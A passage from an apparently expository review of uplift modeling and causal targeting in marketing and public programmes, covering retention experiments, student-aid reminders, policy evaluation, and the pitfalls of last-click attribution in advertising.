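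The other explanation is that the call drew attention to past spending. Customers in the experiment had been spending an average of $76 a month beyond the credit in their plans. Recommending a cheaper plan meant telling them they had been overpaying, and some may have blamed the company. The call did the most harm among people whose spending was variable or falling, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

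Ascarza and her co-authors also conclude that the call did the most harm to customers already at high risk of leaving. The table supports this only weakly. Without a call, churn was between 6.1% and 6.7% in every group, and customers with falling spending were slightly less likely to leave than those with rising spending. The researchers identified the characteristics of risky customers with a model of churn in the whole sample, 84% of whom had received the call. In such a sample, a customer can look risky because the call itself makes her more likely to leave.

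If a firm trains its risk model on its own records and has already called most of its customers, the model will partly predict who leaves after a call. The firm could then put those customers at the top of its next calling list.

Earlier evidence that contact provokes people to leave was weaker. In their review, Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues cite work published in 2000 on a campaign in which customers who did not accept a retention offer left at an above-average rate. The offer may have prompted them to reconsider, or satisfied customers may have accepted it while dissatisfied ones, who were going to leave anyway, did not. The South American experiment had a random control group, which rules out the second explanation for its results. Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues also point out that contact could make some customers more likely to stay, since a generous offer might delight those who stay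 out of habit and strengthen that habit.

### US Bank and two mobile operators

Some of the most striking comparisons come from firms that sell uplift software. Radcliffe and Surry report that US Bank, probably the unnamed North American bank that Stochastic Solutions described, got almost no extra sales from mailing the 30% of customers with the highest response scores. Mailing a different 30%, chosen by an uplift model, produced 90% of the extra sales that mailing everyone did, or three times as many per letter.

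US Bank had also built its own method, which compared customers' predicted response to a mailing with their predicted rate of buying in general and targeted groups where the difference was large. Radcliffe and Surry call this method somewhat useful, but less than half as powerful as their own uplift model.

They also describe two mobile operators. At one, a retention campaign had raised churn from 9% to 10%. An uplift model identified 30% of customers as worth contacting, and limiting the campaign to them brought overall churn below 8% and cut spending by 70%. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) puts churn at 7.8% in what appears to be the same case.

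These figures imply that the campaign's average effect hides opposite effects in the two groups. If contacting 30% of customers lowers overall churn by 1.2 points, it must lower churn among those customers by an average of 4 points. Since contacting everyone raised overall churn by 1 point, the campaign must have raised churn among the other 70% by an average of about 3 points.

The other operator's existing campaign already reduced churn by about 5 points. An uplift model identified 25% of customers whom the campaign barely affected or made more likely to leave. When the operator left them out, the reduction grew to 6 points. By the same arithmetic, contact had raised churn among the excluded customers by about 4 points.

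Radcliffe and Surry estimate that the improvement at each operator was worth roughly $8 million a year per million subscribers. They were selling the method and had little reason to publish failures, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often an uplift model helps or how large the usual gain is. Their results do match the independent experiments' finding that a retention campaign can retain some customers and drive others away.

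### Profit is a different outcome from retention

The customer whose behaviour an offer changes most is not always the most profitable to contact. She may spend very little, or the offer may cost more than she is worth. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* (Lemmens and Gupta, 2020) therefore ranks customers by the change in profit that an offer causes.

A simplified version of the calculation shows why this matters. Let s0 and s1 be a customer's chance of staying without and with the offer, V the value of keeping her, d the cost of a discount that she gets if she stays, and k the cost of contacting her. The expected gain from making the offer is

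(s1 − s0)V − s1·d − k.

Suppose the discount costs $20 and contacting a customer costs $1. One customer is worth $200, and the offer raises her chance of staying from 90% to 95%. The firm gains an expected $10 from retention but spends an expected $19 on the discount and $1 on contact, so it loses $10. Another customer is worth $1,000, and the offer raises her chance of staying from 70% to 73%. The firm gains an expected $30 and spends $15.60, for a profit of $14.40. Ranking the two by the offer's effect on churn would put the unprofitable customer first.

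The discount is expensive when many of the customers who get it would have stayed without it. A firm that counts every retained customer as a success will miss this cost.

Lemmens and Gupta also train their model with a heavier penalty for errors when more profit is at stake, whereas ordinary training penalizes errors of the same size equally for every customer. Their method also determines how many customers to contact. In two field experiments, it was significantly more profitable than competing models, including models that targeted customers by risk or by response to the offer. This result supports targeting by causal effect, provided that the firm measures the effect on the outcome it cares about.

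Athey and her co-authors say that other marketing studies have reached similar conclusions, and cite Devriendt, Berrevoets and Verbeke (2021) as an example. But high-risk customers do not always respond badly. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) examines a subscription business where the subscribers who got retention discounts had a higher risk of leaving than those who didn't, yet stayed at higher rates for most of the period. The two smallest discounts reduced churn the most, which surprised the authors.

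A subscription-based shopping service had been sending messages to customers who, judging by their retention scores, might leave. Sapru (2025), in *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting*, reports a randomized test in which customers with very low scores reacted badly to the messages. *Segment Discovery* (2024) describes a very similar test, possibly the same one. In that test, the message barely affected customers with scores above 0.6 and tended to drive away those with lower scores, whom the company wanted to keep.

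### Reminders to apply for student aid

Experiments on marketing offers are a narrow basis for a general rule, but Athey and her co-authors studied a public programme that encouraged students to renew their applications for federal financial aid before a June deadline. The City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural-science organization, ran the experiments at community colleges in 2017 and 2018. Control students got the college's usual emails. Treated students also got emails and texts with information, for example that many people finish the form in 30 minutes or less, or that the student's own status was "NOT RENEWED".

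The 2017 experiment covered 25,167 students at three colleges, half of whom got the extra reminders. The reminders raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37% to 43%. In the 2018 experiment, which covered 40,638 students, they raised it from 38% to 50%. But only 14% of the 2018 students were in the control group, so the authors used the 2017 data to compare targeting rules.

They asked what would have happened if the university could send reminders to only half the students. They estimated each student's response with a causal forest of 3,000 trees, and found that reminding the half with the highest estimates would raise filing from 36.5% to 41.2%. That is 68% of the benefit of reminding everyone (95% confidence interval 60% to 77%), compared with the 50% expected from reminding a random half.

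A university might instead give priority to the students least likely to file, since they seem to need reminders most and have the most room to improve. Reminding only that half of the students would have raised filing to about 38.5%, a gain of less than a third of the full benefit and clearly worse than choosing at random. So the half most likely to file would have gained more than two-thirds of the benefit. When reminders could go to a large share of students, ranking the most likely filers first even beat the causal forest.

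The authors suggest that a text message is a weak intervention, which can help a student who was already close to filing but does little for one who was unlikely to file at all. For instance, students who had dropped out by the time the reminders went out responded less. A stronger intervention, such as sitting down with each student to complete the form, might produce a different pattern.

The best policy combined a prediction of the baseline with an experimental estimate of the effect. The authors first used control students to predict each student's chance of filing without a reminder. They then assumed that a reminder adds the same amount, β, to every student's log-odds of filing:

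log[P / (1 − P)] = α(x) + βt.

Here P is the chance of filing, α(x) is the student's log-odds of filing without a reminder, and t is 1 if the student gets reminders and 0 if not. The same increase in log-odds changes the probability most when the probability is near 50%, so the model predicts the largest effects for students near that point, much as in the nudging model of Fernández-Loría and Loría. Sending reminders to the half of students with the largest predicted effects captured about 75% of the benefit, with an interval of 67% to 84%.

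The causal forest had to estimate from the experiment how the effect varied with every characteristic. The simpler model took most of its information from the baseline, which is much easier to predict, and used the experiment mainly to estimate the effect of a reminder. A more complex hybrid, which also used the causal forest's estimates, did about as well or slightly worse. These results favour causal targeting over targeting the least likely filers, but they also show that predicting the baseline can be very useful if an experiment establishes how the effect depends on it.

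The university had little reason to target reminders, because they are cheap and the authors found no sign that they discouraged anyone from filing. Reminding only a well-chosen half of the students gives up a quarter of the benefit of reminding all of them. Targeting would matter if staff time or students' attention were scarce.

### When need should count for more than effect

Public agencies often help the people at greatest risk first. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) gives examples from humanitarian aid, housing for homeless people and school early-warning systems. An agency can predict risk from records it already has, while estimating effects usually requires an experiment that may be slow, expensive or ethically contentious.

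Doctors face the same choice. Athey and her co-authors cite Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), who compared a "high-risk" approach to treating high blood pressure, which gives priority to patients in the most danger, with a "high-benefit" approach, which gives priority to those whom treatment would help most. In development economics, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) framed the choice as between "deprivation" and "impact".

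There is a good argument for putting need first even when someone else would gain more money. Suppose a charity can give a grant to one of two households. The first lives on $50 a month, and the grant would raise this to $70. The second lives on $200 and would invest the grant well enough to reach $250. The extra $20 probably matters more to the first household than the extra $50 does to the second. If we measure well-being by the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics, the first household gains about 0.34 and the second about 0.22.

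Under this argument, the charity still targets by causal effect, but it measures each household's gain in well-being instead of dollars. More generally, an agency can give each person a weight w(x) that reflects need and rank people by w(x)τ(x). This ranking is the same as the ordinary effect rule if everyone has the same weight, and it puts the neediest first if everyone would gain the same amount. A very needy person whom the programme can't help gets no priority.

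Someone could reject even this weighted rule. A person's desperate circumstances may give her a claim to help, and it may seem unfair to pass her over because she is unlikely to improve. Better estimates of effects can't settle that disagreement, but an agency can use them to see what it gives up by putting the neediest first. This is relevant to Liu and colleagues' demand that agencies defend this priority as a moral choice.

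Sharma and Wilder tested how much difference such preferences make. They used five randomized trials: cash grants to very poor families in India, job training, liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and smaller classes in Tennessee schools. For each, they predicted people's outcomes without treatment and checked whether those at greatest risk gained most from treatment. In most of the trials, people at greatest risk gained more on average, but people at similar risk differed widely in how much they gained.

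The authors then gave people at higher risk more weight in the total. The weight is proportional to e^(αb), where b is a person's risk percentile on a scale from 0 to 1. When α is 2.2, a person at the 75th percentile counts about three times as much as one at the 25th. The authors also tried a measure that multiplies everyone's well-being together, so the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has less.

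When the estimates of individual effects were reliable, targeting by effect usually did better than targeting by risk, even with a strong preference for helping people at high risk. It often did better even after the authors biased the estimates by removing the treated people who had benefited most and the untreated people who would have benefited least.

The information available in most of the trials was not good enough to predict who would benefit. To get reliable estimates, Sharma and Wilder gave their model part of the outcome in advance, which no agency could do. Their results therefore show that targeting by effect can achieve a lot when the estimates are reliable, but not that an agency with ordinary data would do better with it. They also show that moral concern for people at risk is not enough by itself to justify targeting by risk.

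### Evaluating a policy without deploying it

Athey and her co-authors used an experiment in which reminders went out at random to estimate how each of their targeting rules would have performed, without ever sending reminders according to any of them. Most of the independent comparisons above use some version of this method.

Suppose a firm randomly calls half of 1,000 customers and later wants to evaluate a policy that would call a particular 300 of them. The experiment will have called about 150 of those 300 and not called about 350 of the other 700. By chance, it treated these 500 or so customers as the policy would have, so their average outcome estimates what the policy would achieve. The firm ignores the remaining customers because the experiment treated them differently than the policy would have.

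If the experiment did not split people evenly, some kinds of match are rarer than others, and each match must count in inverse proportion to its probability. In the South American experiment, 84% of customers got a call. A customer who matches a policy by receiving a call therefore counts about 1.2 times, and one who matches by receiving none counts about 6.4 times. In general, if T is 1 for treated people and p(x) is their probability of treatment, the value of a policy π is

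E[Y(π(X))] = E[π(X)·T·Y / p(X) + (1 − π(X))·(1 − T)·Y / (1 − p(X))].

One experiment can evaluate any number of policies this way, including ones devised after it began. But the analyst must not evaluate a policy on the same people whose results shaped it, for the same reason that causal forests use honest splitting. Athey and her co-authors therefore divided students into ten groups and evaluated the policy for each group with a model fitted to the other nine.

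The estimates can also be very noisy. Sapru's comparison of retention policies illustrates this well. A causal forest chose 6.47% of customers to contact, and the company's existing rule, based on retention scores, chose 34.69%. Sapru estimated retention under each policy with the formula above and with a variant that divides by the total of the weights instead of the number of customers:

| Policy | Retention, standard formula | Retention, variant |
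|---|---|---|
| Causal forest | 95.8% | 93.4% |
| Retention score | 92.4% | 93.0% |
| Difference (points) | 3.4 | 0.4 |

With enough data, the two methods should agree. The standard formula overestimates when more people than expected happen to match the policy, because each match adds to the total. For the causal forest, the ratio of the two estimates implies that the weights added up to almost 3% more than they should have. This excess appears to account for most of the 3.4-point advantage.

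The larger estimate is also hard to believe. Sapru reports that the causal forest's policy improved retention by 3.9% compared with contacting nobody. Since the policy contacted only 6.47% of customers, the messages would have had to raise those customers' retention by more than 50 percentage points on average. The smaller difference of 0.4 points is more plausible, but Sapru gives no margin of error for it, so this test is weak evidence that the effect rule did better.

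Analysts can reduce the noise by combining the experiment with a predictive model, as both Athey et al. and Sharma and Wilder did. They first predict what each person would do with and without treatment. For people whose actual treatment matches the one being evaluated, they then add the prediction error, weighted as before. Good predictions keep the errors and the noise small, and randomization makes the estimate correct on average even if the predictions are bad.

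These calculations don't show how a policy would perform under conditions that differ from those of the experiment. A phone company's customers may change, or a competitor may cut its prices. People also influence one another. Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues cite evidence that customers are more likely to leave a company when their contacts do, so concentrating offers on groups of friends could have effects that making offers at random would not reveal. And if a company keeps rewarding customers who seem ready to leave, others may learn to threaten to leave.

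In another part of his study, Sapru tested a policy more directly by deploying it in a live experiment on how much customers had to spend to earn a reward. Using an uplift model to choose which customers got a lower threshold raised revenue by 0.36% (p = 0.040) compared with giving everyone the higher one. This suggests that personalized thresholds helped, but no group had thresholds chosen by an outcome model, so the experiment didn't test whether targeting by effect was better than targeting by outcome.

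To compare those two rules directly, a firm only needs to randomize the offer among customers whom one rule would select and the other would not.

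## When predicted outcomes are the better guide in practice

When estimates of uplift are noisy, a firm may do better to target customers using a steadier prediction of another quantity. Carlos Fernández-Loría and Foster Provost argue this in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, and suggest that marketers who target by predicted outcomes are not always naive. They point out that making a decision takes less information than estimating an effect. If an offer is worth making whenever it raises the chance of a purchase by at least one percentage point, the firm doesn't need to know whether a customer's uplift is two points or ten.

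### Errors that change a decision

Suppose a letter is worth sending to customers whose uplift exceeds 0.5 points, and the true uplift in some group is 1.0. The firm should write to this group, so it makes a mistake only if its estimate falls below 0.5. With normally distributed errors, four possible estimates would perform as follows:

| Average estimate | Standard error | Mean squared error | Chance of the wrong decision |
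|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (unbiased) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 98% |
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.01 | almost zero |

The unbiased estimate averages only one standard error above the threshold, while the estimate that averages 0.8 is typically three standard errors away from it. The estimate that averages 2.0 has four times the mean squared error of the unbiased one, but it almost never leads the firm to the wrong decision, because overstating a worthwhile effect doesn't change what the firm should do.

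With nine times as much data, the unbiased estimate would have a standard error of about 0.17 and would match the 0.1% error rate. The estimate that averages 0.3 would fall on the wrong side of the threshold more often with more data, because it would vary less around that average.

A model that overstated everyone's uplift by a full point would lead the firm to write to everyone, including people whom the letter barely affects. If the firm has a fixed number of letters, though, this error is harmless because only the order of the scores matters. A response score overstates uplift by the baseline, μ0(x), which can differ between people, but it can still rank them well if baselines are higher where effects are larger.

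### The Criteo test

Fernández-Loría and Provost tested their argument on the Criteo advertising data that Singh later used to compare uplift methods. The data cover 13,979,592 users and include 11 characteristics for each. Criteo had advertised to a random 85% of these users.

The researchers trained two models on four-fifths of the data. One was a causal tree, a type of uplift tree, which estimated the ad's effect on conversion (taking the action the advertiser wants). The other was an ordinary decision tree, which predicted conversion without the ad. The ordinary tree was trained only on users who had not been assigned the ad, so the causal tree had more than six times as much data. On the remaining fifth, they estimated the conversion rate that would result from advertising to any given share of users, starting with those who had the highest scores from each tree. The ordinary tree did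 at least as well as the causal tree at every share.

Fernández-Loría and Provost explain that the characteristics that predicted conversion also predicted larger effects, and that conversion was much easier to predict than the effects were. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the customers in a segment buy without a letter and 1.1% buy with one, and the firm has records of 10,000 customers in each condition. The standard error is about 0.1 percentage points for the purchase rate, a tenth of the rate, and about 0.14 points for the uplift, which is only 0.1 points.

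*Causal Classification* (2022), by the same two researchers, concludes that some firms may be able to make good decisions without any data on how people behave when treated. The Criteo result supports this, but the outcome tree benefited from the experiment because the experiment's untreated users were a random sample. A firm that already advertises to its most likely buyers has few records of how such people behave without ads.

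They also cite a food chain that advertised to the people most likely to convert and gained 40% more prospective new customers than it would have by advertising to the general population. This compares the response model with untargeted advertising, not with an uplift model. An estimate that 35% of purchases on Amazon come from recommendations is much weaker evidence, since some of those customers would have found the product anyway.

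### Choosing a playlist system at Spotify

A model can also learn the decision directly, without accurately estimating outcomes or effects. In *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* (2023), Fernández-Loría, Provost and three colleagues tried this on 770 million records from Spotify, which had randomly assigned listeners to its existing playlist-building system or one of three new ones. They wanted to choose the system that would lead each listener to stream the most songs.

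An outcome method predicted the number of streams under each system and chose the highest. An effect method predicted how much each new system would add to the existing one. An assignment method treated the choice as a classification problem, in which each listener's record counts in favour of the system they got, weighted by their number of streams divided by the probability of getting that system. A listener who streamed ten songs adds about 11.5 to the total for the existing system, which 86.68% of listeners got, or about 225 to the total for a new system, which 4.44% got. For each group of similar listeners, the method chooses the system with the largest total.

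The advantage is easiest to see with a model that can split people only once. Suppose a treatment changes the outcomes of three equal groups by −1, +2 and +9. A model trained to estimate effects as accurately as possible separates the last group from the other two. It then predicts an average effect of +0.5 for the first two groups and recommends treating everyone, which harms the first group. A model trained to make good decisions separates the first group from the others. Its estimate of +5.5 for the other two is wrong for both, but it recommends treating only the groups that benefit.

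| Method | Increase in streams over the existing system |
|---|---|
| Predict outcomes | 2.88% |
| Predict effects | 2.78% |
| Predict the best assignment | 3.71% |

Giving everyone the system that did best on average produced no significant increase. The assignment method made the best choices even though its effect estimates were the least accurate of the three methods, and it kept its advantage when trained on more than half a billion records. The researchers caution that the ranking of methods could differ with other data or algorithms.

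The outcome method in this study predicts what each listener would do under each of the four systems and compares the predictions, much as the two-model method compares treated and untreated customers, so it is not a response model. The study is therefore good evidence for training a model on the decision it will make, but not for ignoring the untreated.

### How much data an uplift model needs

Radcliffe and Surry offer two rules of thumb for sample size. The control group should be at least ten times larger for building an uplift model than for measuring a campaign's average effect. For yes-or-no outcomes, the average uplift multiplied by the size of each group should be at least 500, so an uplift of 0.1 percentage points requires 500,000 treated customers and 500,000 controls.

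In the North American bank's first mailing, 1.1% of mailed customers and 0.9% of controls bought. An effect of that size would be two standard errors from zero with about 20,000 customers in each group. Modeling how the effect varies would require 250,000 in each group under the second rule. That is about twelve times as many, which roughly agrees with the first rule.

The rule also gives the cost of a control group. If the bank would otherwise have mailed everyone, not mailing 250,000 customers means giving up 500 extra sales. At $1,000 a sale and 50 cents a letter, the bank would lose $500,000 in sales and save $125,000 in postage.

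Passing the test does not guarantee that an uplift model will outperform an outcome model. The 2017 student-aid experiment passes, with a product of about 750, and its causal forest did much better than random selection. The Criteo training data had a product of about 2,000, four times the minimum, but the causal tree did no better than the outcome tree.

### Conditions that favour each approach

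Fernández-Loría and Provost consider an outcome model reasonable when outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, and the firm only needs to rank people. If outcomes are much easier to estimate, a weaker correlation is enough. Radcliffe and Surry, who favour uplift models, give a checklist that is largely consistent with these conditions.

| Circumstance | Outcome model | Uplift model |
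|---|---|---|
| Relation between baseline and effect | Likely buyers respond most | Likely buyers respond least |
| Purchases without the action | Rare, as with an unknown brand | Common, as with weekly shoppers |
| Harmful effects | Unlikely | Likely |
| Other influences on customers | Few | Many campaigns at once |
| Experimental data | Little or none | Large treated and control groups |

If almost nobody would buy from the unknown brand without the letter, μ0(x) is close to zero and μ1(x) is nearly the same as τ(x). A response model then estimates almost the right quantity, while an uplift model adds noise by subtracting an estimate of μ0(x).

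The best reason to prefer uplift models to outcome models is that an action can have harmful effects. Radcliffe and Surry expect such effects when the action is intrusive, when customers are already unhappy, and when the firm benefits if customers do nothing. All three can apply to a retention call. Fernández-Loría and Provost accept that outcome models have performed poorly in retention because of harmful effects.

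Radcliffe and Surry end by quoting the statistician John Tukey, who preferred an approximate answer to the right question over an exact answer to the wrong one. Fernández-Loría and Provost cite another statistician, George Box, and ask which model is more useful. Tukey's preference is sound if the approximate answer is good enough to act on, but an answer from a small experiment may not be.

### When a score ranks people by effect

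Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025), in *The Amenability Framework*, study when a score will rank people by an action's effect on them without estimating that effect. They call a person's tendency to be influenced by the action "amenability". A score produces the right order if it differs between people only because their amenability differs, and if its average always rises or always falls with amenability.

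Real scores seldom meet these conditions exactly, so the authors also calculate how good an imperfect score has to be. Let ρ be the correlation between the true effect and the quantity that the score estimates. In their simplified model, the effect estimate and the score both contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. True effects vary between people with a standard deviation of 1/λ, and the quantity behind the score varies with a standard deviation of λ. A large λ therefore means that effects are hard to detect and outcomes are easy to predict. The correlations with the true effect are

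effect estimate: 1 / √(λ² + 1)

outcome score: λρ / √(λ² + 1).

The outcome score follows the true effect more closely when λρ > 1. If λ is 2, a correlation ρ above 0.5 is enough. In the mailing example with four segments, the correlation between response score and uplift was about 0.08, so λ would have to exceed 12.

A bias that grows with the effect can improve a ranking because it moves people's scores further apart. Suppose two customers have true uplifts of 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.1. Unbiased estimates will put them in the wrong order about 24% of the time. If their chances of buying without a letter are 0.6% and 0.3%, a model that estimates these chances equally precisely will put the customers in the wrong order only about 2% of the time.

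Fernández-Loría and Loría found this pattern when they reanalyzed the Criteo data with a more powerful kind of model. They repeated the comparison on 100 random splits, with 10 million training records in each. A model that predicted conversion without the ad ranked users better than a model that predicted the ad's effect on conversion, and four other methods of estimating effects did not beat the conversion model. The conversion model greatly overestimated the effects, but most of all for the users whose effects were largest.

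The same approach is riskier in retention, according to the same paper. In advertising, likely buyers are more persuadable because they are closer to a purchase and the ad probably appeals to them more. In retention, most customers will stay, so those most likely to leave are closer to changing their minds. But a discount or loyalty reward may appeal more to customers who already like the company. These two tendencies work against each other, which could explain why targeting customers by their risk of leaving did badly in Ascarza's experiments.

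For firms without an experiment, the authors provide a check based on the nudging model described earlier. If most people are unlikely to act, ranking by baseline is correct as long as

highest predicted baseline < (1 − largest plausible effect) / 2.

If no effect could exceed 10 percentage points, the check requires every baseline to be below 45%. In the Criteo data, 99% of users had predicted conversion rates of 16% or less, well below this limit, though a few exceeded 70%. But the check assumes that the action pushes everyone equally, and retention is difficult because the pushes are unequal.

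### Correcting an outcome model with a small experiment

Even when predicted purchase rates rank customers well, a firm can't use them alone to decide how many to target, because a baseline rate of 4% doesn't mean an uplift of 4 percentage points. Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Fine-Tuning and Effect Calibration of Non-Causal Predictive Models*, use a small experiment to convert such scores into effect estimates.

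Their simpler method, calibration, multiplies every score by one number and adds another:

estimated effect = a + b × score.

The experiment only has to determine a and b, so it can be small. Calibration with a positive b keeps the scores in the same order, but fine-tuning can change the order because it corrects different groups by different amounts. If a group's scores average 3 points but its average effect in the experiment is 1 point, fine-tuning for accurate estimates subtracts 2 points from each score in that group. Other versions of fine-tuning choose corrections that improve the ranking or the decision about whom to treat. The best student-aid policy also combined a baseline prediction with an experiment.

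In simulations, a causal tree soon beat the raw scores at estimating effect sizes, but it needed at least four times as much data to match them at deciding whom to treat and sixteen times as much to match them at ranking. Calibrated scores estimated effects about as well as a conventional causal model trained on 8 to 16 times more data. With very small experiments, fine-tuning made the scores worse because it treated noise as real differences between groups. These results depend on the simulation's design, which provided nearly perfect baseline predictions and set a correlation of 0.5 between the influences on baselines and those on effects.

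They then tried the methods on the Criteo data, starting from a model that predicted who would visit the advertiser's website without seeing an ad. They trained it on a million untreated users and used separate experiments of 10,000 to 250,000 users to correct its scores. No method that used the experimental data ranked users better than the original scores did, but calibration helped estimate the size of effects. With 40,000 users in the experiment, it reduced the mean squared error by about 70% compared with predicting the same effect for everyone, while causal models built from scratch reduced it by nearly 60%.

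The causal models were unlikely to do well in this test because the experiments were too small. The ad raised conversion by 0.12 percentage points, so Radcliffe and Surry's rule would require about 417,000 users in each group, and the largest experiment had 125,000. The test is therefore fair only for firms with small experiments. The earlier Criteo comparisons gave the causal models plenty of data, but all of these results come from one company's advertising data, so they don't independently confirm one another.

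### Testing a proxy before relying on it

One objection is that a firm can't know whether its outcome scores rank people by effect unless it runs an experiment. Fernández-Loría and Loría acknowledge that their assumptions can't be tested directly without experimental data, and suggest relying on theory and knowledge of the business. This is a weak safeguard. US Bank could plausibly have argued that a letter about a product would have the most effect on customers interested in it, yet its response model produced almost no extra sales.

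The reply shows that a firm needs an experiment, but it doesn't show that the firm needs an uplift model. Fernández-Loría and Provost note that evaluating a model usually takes much less data than training one to predict individual effects. To evaluate an outcome model, a firm can randomly withhold the action from some of the people the model selects and measure one average effect. In the bank example, the sample required would be closer to the 20,000 customers per group needed for measurement than to the 250,000 needed for modelling. This test can show that the selected customers respond to the action, but it can't rule out a better ranking.

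The design of the test also matters. Firms often run a "champion versus challenger" experiment, which randomly assigns each customer to the old targeting policy or the new one and compares the totals. *Efficiently Evaluating Targeting Policies* (Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis, 2020) recommends a different design and estimation method. The usual design is wasteful partly because it includes customers whom both policies treat identically, who add noise but can't reveal any difference between the policies. If they make up 80% of customers, and outcomes are as variable among them as among the rest, comparing only the other 20% gives the same precision with a fifth as many customers.

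*A Sample Size Calculation for Training and Certifying Targeting Policies* (Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis, 2025) calculates how many customers a firm needs to train a policy and then show that it beats a baseline in a statistical test on new data. If the baseline is the firm's current outcome model, the firm could use this calculation to judge whether replacing the model is realistic before paying for the experiment. *Policy-Aware Sampling* proposes reducing the cost by experimenting mainly on customers for whom an error in the estimated effect would lose the most profit. Under the threshold rule, there is little value in learning more about a customer whose uplift is clearly far above or below the cost of the action.

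Public agencies may be reluctant to withhold help from people in need, but they can randomize who gets help while giving needier people a higher probability of receiving it. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) develops a method for setting these probabilities and tests it on data from human services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The agency could often keep 90% of the value of targeting the neediest people while still randomizing enough to learn the programme's effect.

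## How credit rules reward an optimizer for what would have happened anyway

A firm that withholds an offer from some customers can measure the offer's effect. Online advertisers usually rely on attribution instead, in which a rule assigns a purchase to an ad that the customer saw or clicked beforehand. Under the common last-click rule, the last ad the customer clicked gets the credit if the click came within a set period before the purchase, often seven days.

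Advertisers want to measure incrementality, which *Explaining incrementality* (Rijo, 2026) defines as the share of business outcomes that advertising caused. Last-click attribution is cheap because it needs no control group, but it treats every purchase that follows a click as caused by the ad.

### From a purchase to a higher bid

Attribution also affects which ads a firm buys. Websites auction the space for an ad when someone loads a page, and software bids for it. A typical bid is the predicted chance of a credited purchase multiplied by the price the advertiser will pay for one. The software then trains on the credited purchases and raises its bids for people who resemble those buyers.

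Suppose a shoe shop spends $1,000 advertising to each of two groups of 10,000 people. People in the first group put shoes in their online basket yesterday and left without paying. People in the second have never visited the shop.

| Group | Buy without ads | Buy with ads | Credited sales (last click) | Extra sales | Cost per credited sale | Cost per extra sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full baskets | 800 | 820 | 300 | 20 | $3.33 | $50.00 |
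| Newcomers | 20 | 80 | 50 | 60 | $20.00 | $16.67 |

Credited sales cost one-sixth as much in the first group, so the software will move money there. If it spends the second $1,000 on another 10,000 people with full baskets, credited sales will rise from 350 to 600, while the sales the ads cause will fall from 80 to 40.

As with the response rule for mailings, the shop's accounts don't show what people would have bought anyway. A credit rule also rewards timing. An ad that appears just before a purchase can get the credit without having any effect, while an ad that first interested the customer three weeks earlier gets none. The last-click rule can therefore give an ad too little credit as well as too much. In the example, ads caused 60 sales among newcomers but got credit for only 50, because some people saw an ad and came back later without clicking on it.

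Counting views as well as clicks would not solve the problem. If every buyer had seen an ad recently, the shop would credit its ads with all 820 purchases in the first group.

### Paying for visitors who were already coming

People who type "eBay" into a search engine are probably trying to reach eBay's site. For years, eBay bought ads that appeared above the free link to its site, and paid for each click. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports what happened when eBay turned such ads off.

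In 2012, eBay stopped advertising on searches for its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but continued on Google. About 99.5% of the ad clicks it lost came back through free links. Blake and colleagues found no measurable short-term benefit from these ads.

Ads on other searches, such as "used guitar", had a better chance of attracting someone who wasn't already thinking of eBay. The company tested these ads by turning them off in about 30% of America's 210 media markets, chosen at random. A simple comparison of sales with ad spending had given an estimated return on investment of more than 4,000%, which stayed above 1,000% after adjustments for time and place. The estimate from the experiment was −63%, with a 95% confidence interval from −124% to −3%.

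An ad that has no effect earns a return of −100%, because the advertiser loses everything it spent. The interval includes −100%, so the ads may have had no effect on average. They almost certainly lost money in the short term. The ads influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the spending went on frequent customers, whose purchases the ads did not change.

These results come from one of the best-known shopping sites in the world. A small shop that stopped advertising on its own name might lose visitors to a competitor that bought the ad space. The experiments also measured short-term returns, so they could leave out the value of a new customer who keeps buying for years.

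### Clicks on recommendations

A shop can make the same mistake when it judges its own software. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. Amazon could count the click as a success for its recommendations, but someone who wants gloves may also want a hat and might have searched for one anyway.

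The researchers used nine months of browsing records covering 2.1 million people and 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages. About 30% of the visits came through recommendations. To find out how many of these the recommendations caused, they looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed nearly level. The level direct traffic suggests that the additional visitors had no particular interest in the recommended products beforehand, so those who clicked on one probably did so because they saw the recommendation.

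Suppose a book's page normally gets 100 visits and 12 clicks on recommendations a day, and one day it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The 1,000 extra visits produced 30 extra clicks, so recommendations cause about 3 clicks per 100 visits. On a normal day, then, they cause about 3 of the 12 clicks, and the other 9 come from people who would have reached the recommended product anyway.

Sharma and colleagues found more than 4,000 products with suitable jumps in traffic. Recommendations caused about 3 clicks per 100 visits, about a quarter of the clicks they normally received. At least 75% of the clicks would probably have happened anyway.

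The estimate could be too low, because requiring steady traffic to the recommended products favoured products that few people wanted. It could also be too high for the whole system, because the method estimates effects one page at a time, and people would probably search more if Amazon removed every recommendation. The sample also over-represented popular products and e-books.

If 30% of visits come through recommendations and a quarter of those would not have happened otherwise, recommendations cause about 8% of all visits. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomized trial on another site that gives this estimate some support. In that trial, with 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site, recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%.

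A recommendation system that learns from clicks treats all 12 clicks in the example as equally good. It can improve its score by predicting what shoppers are about to look for, even if it never shows them anything they would have missed.

### Bidding on lift

Advertisers often hire a company called a demand-side platform to bid for them in ad auctions. *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2015) shows why such a platform may lose money by serving its client well.

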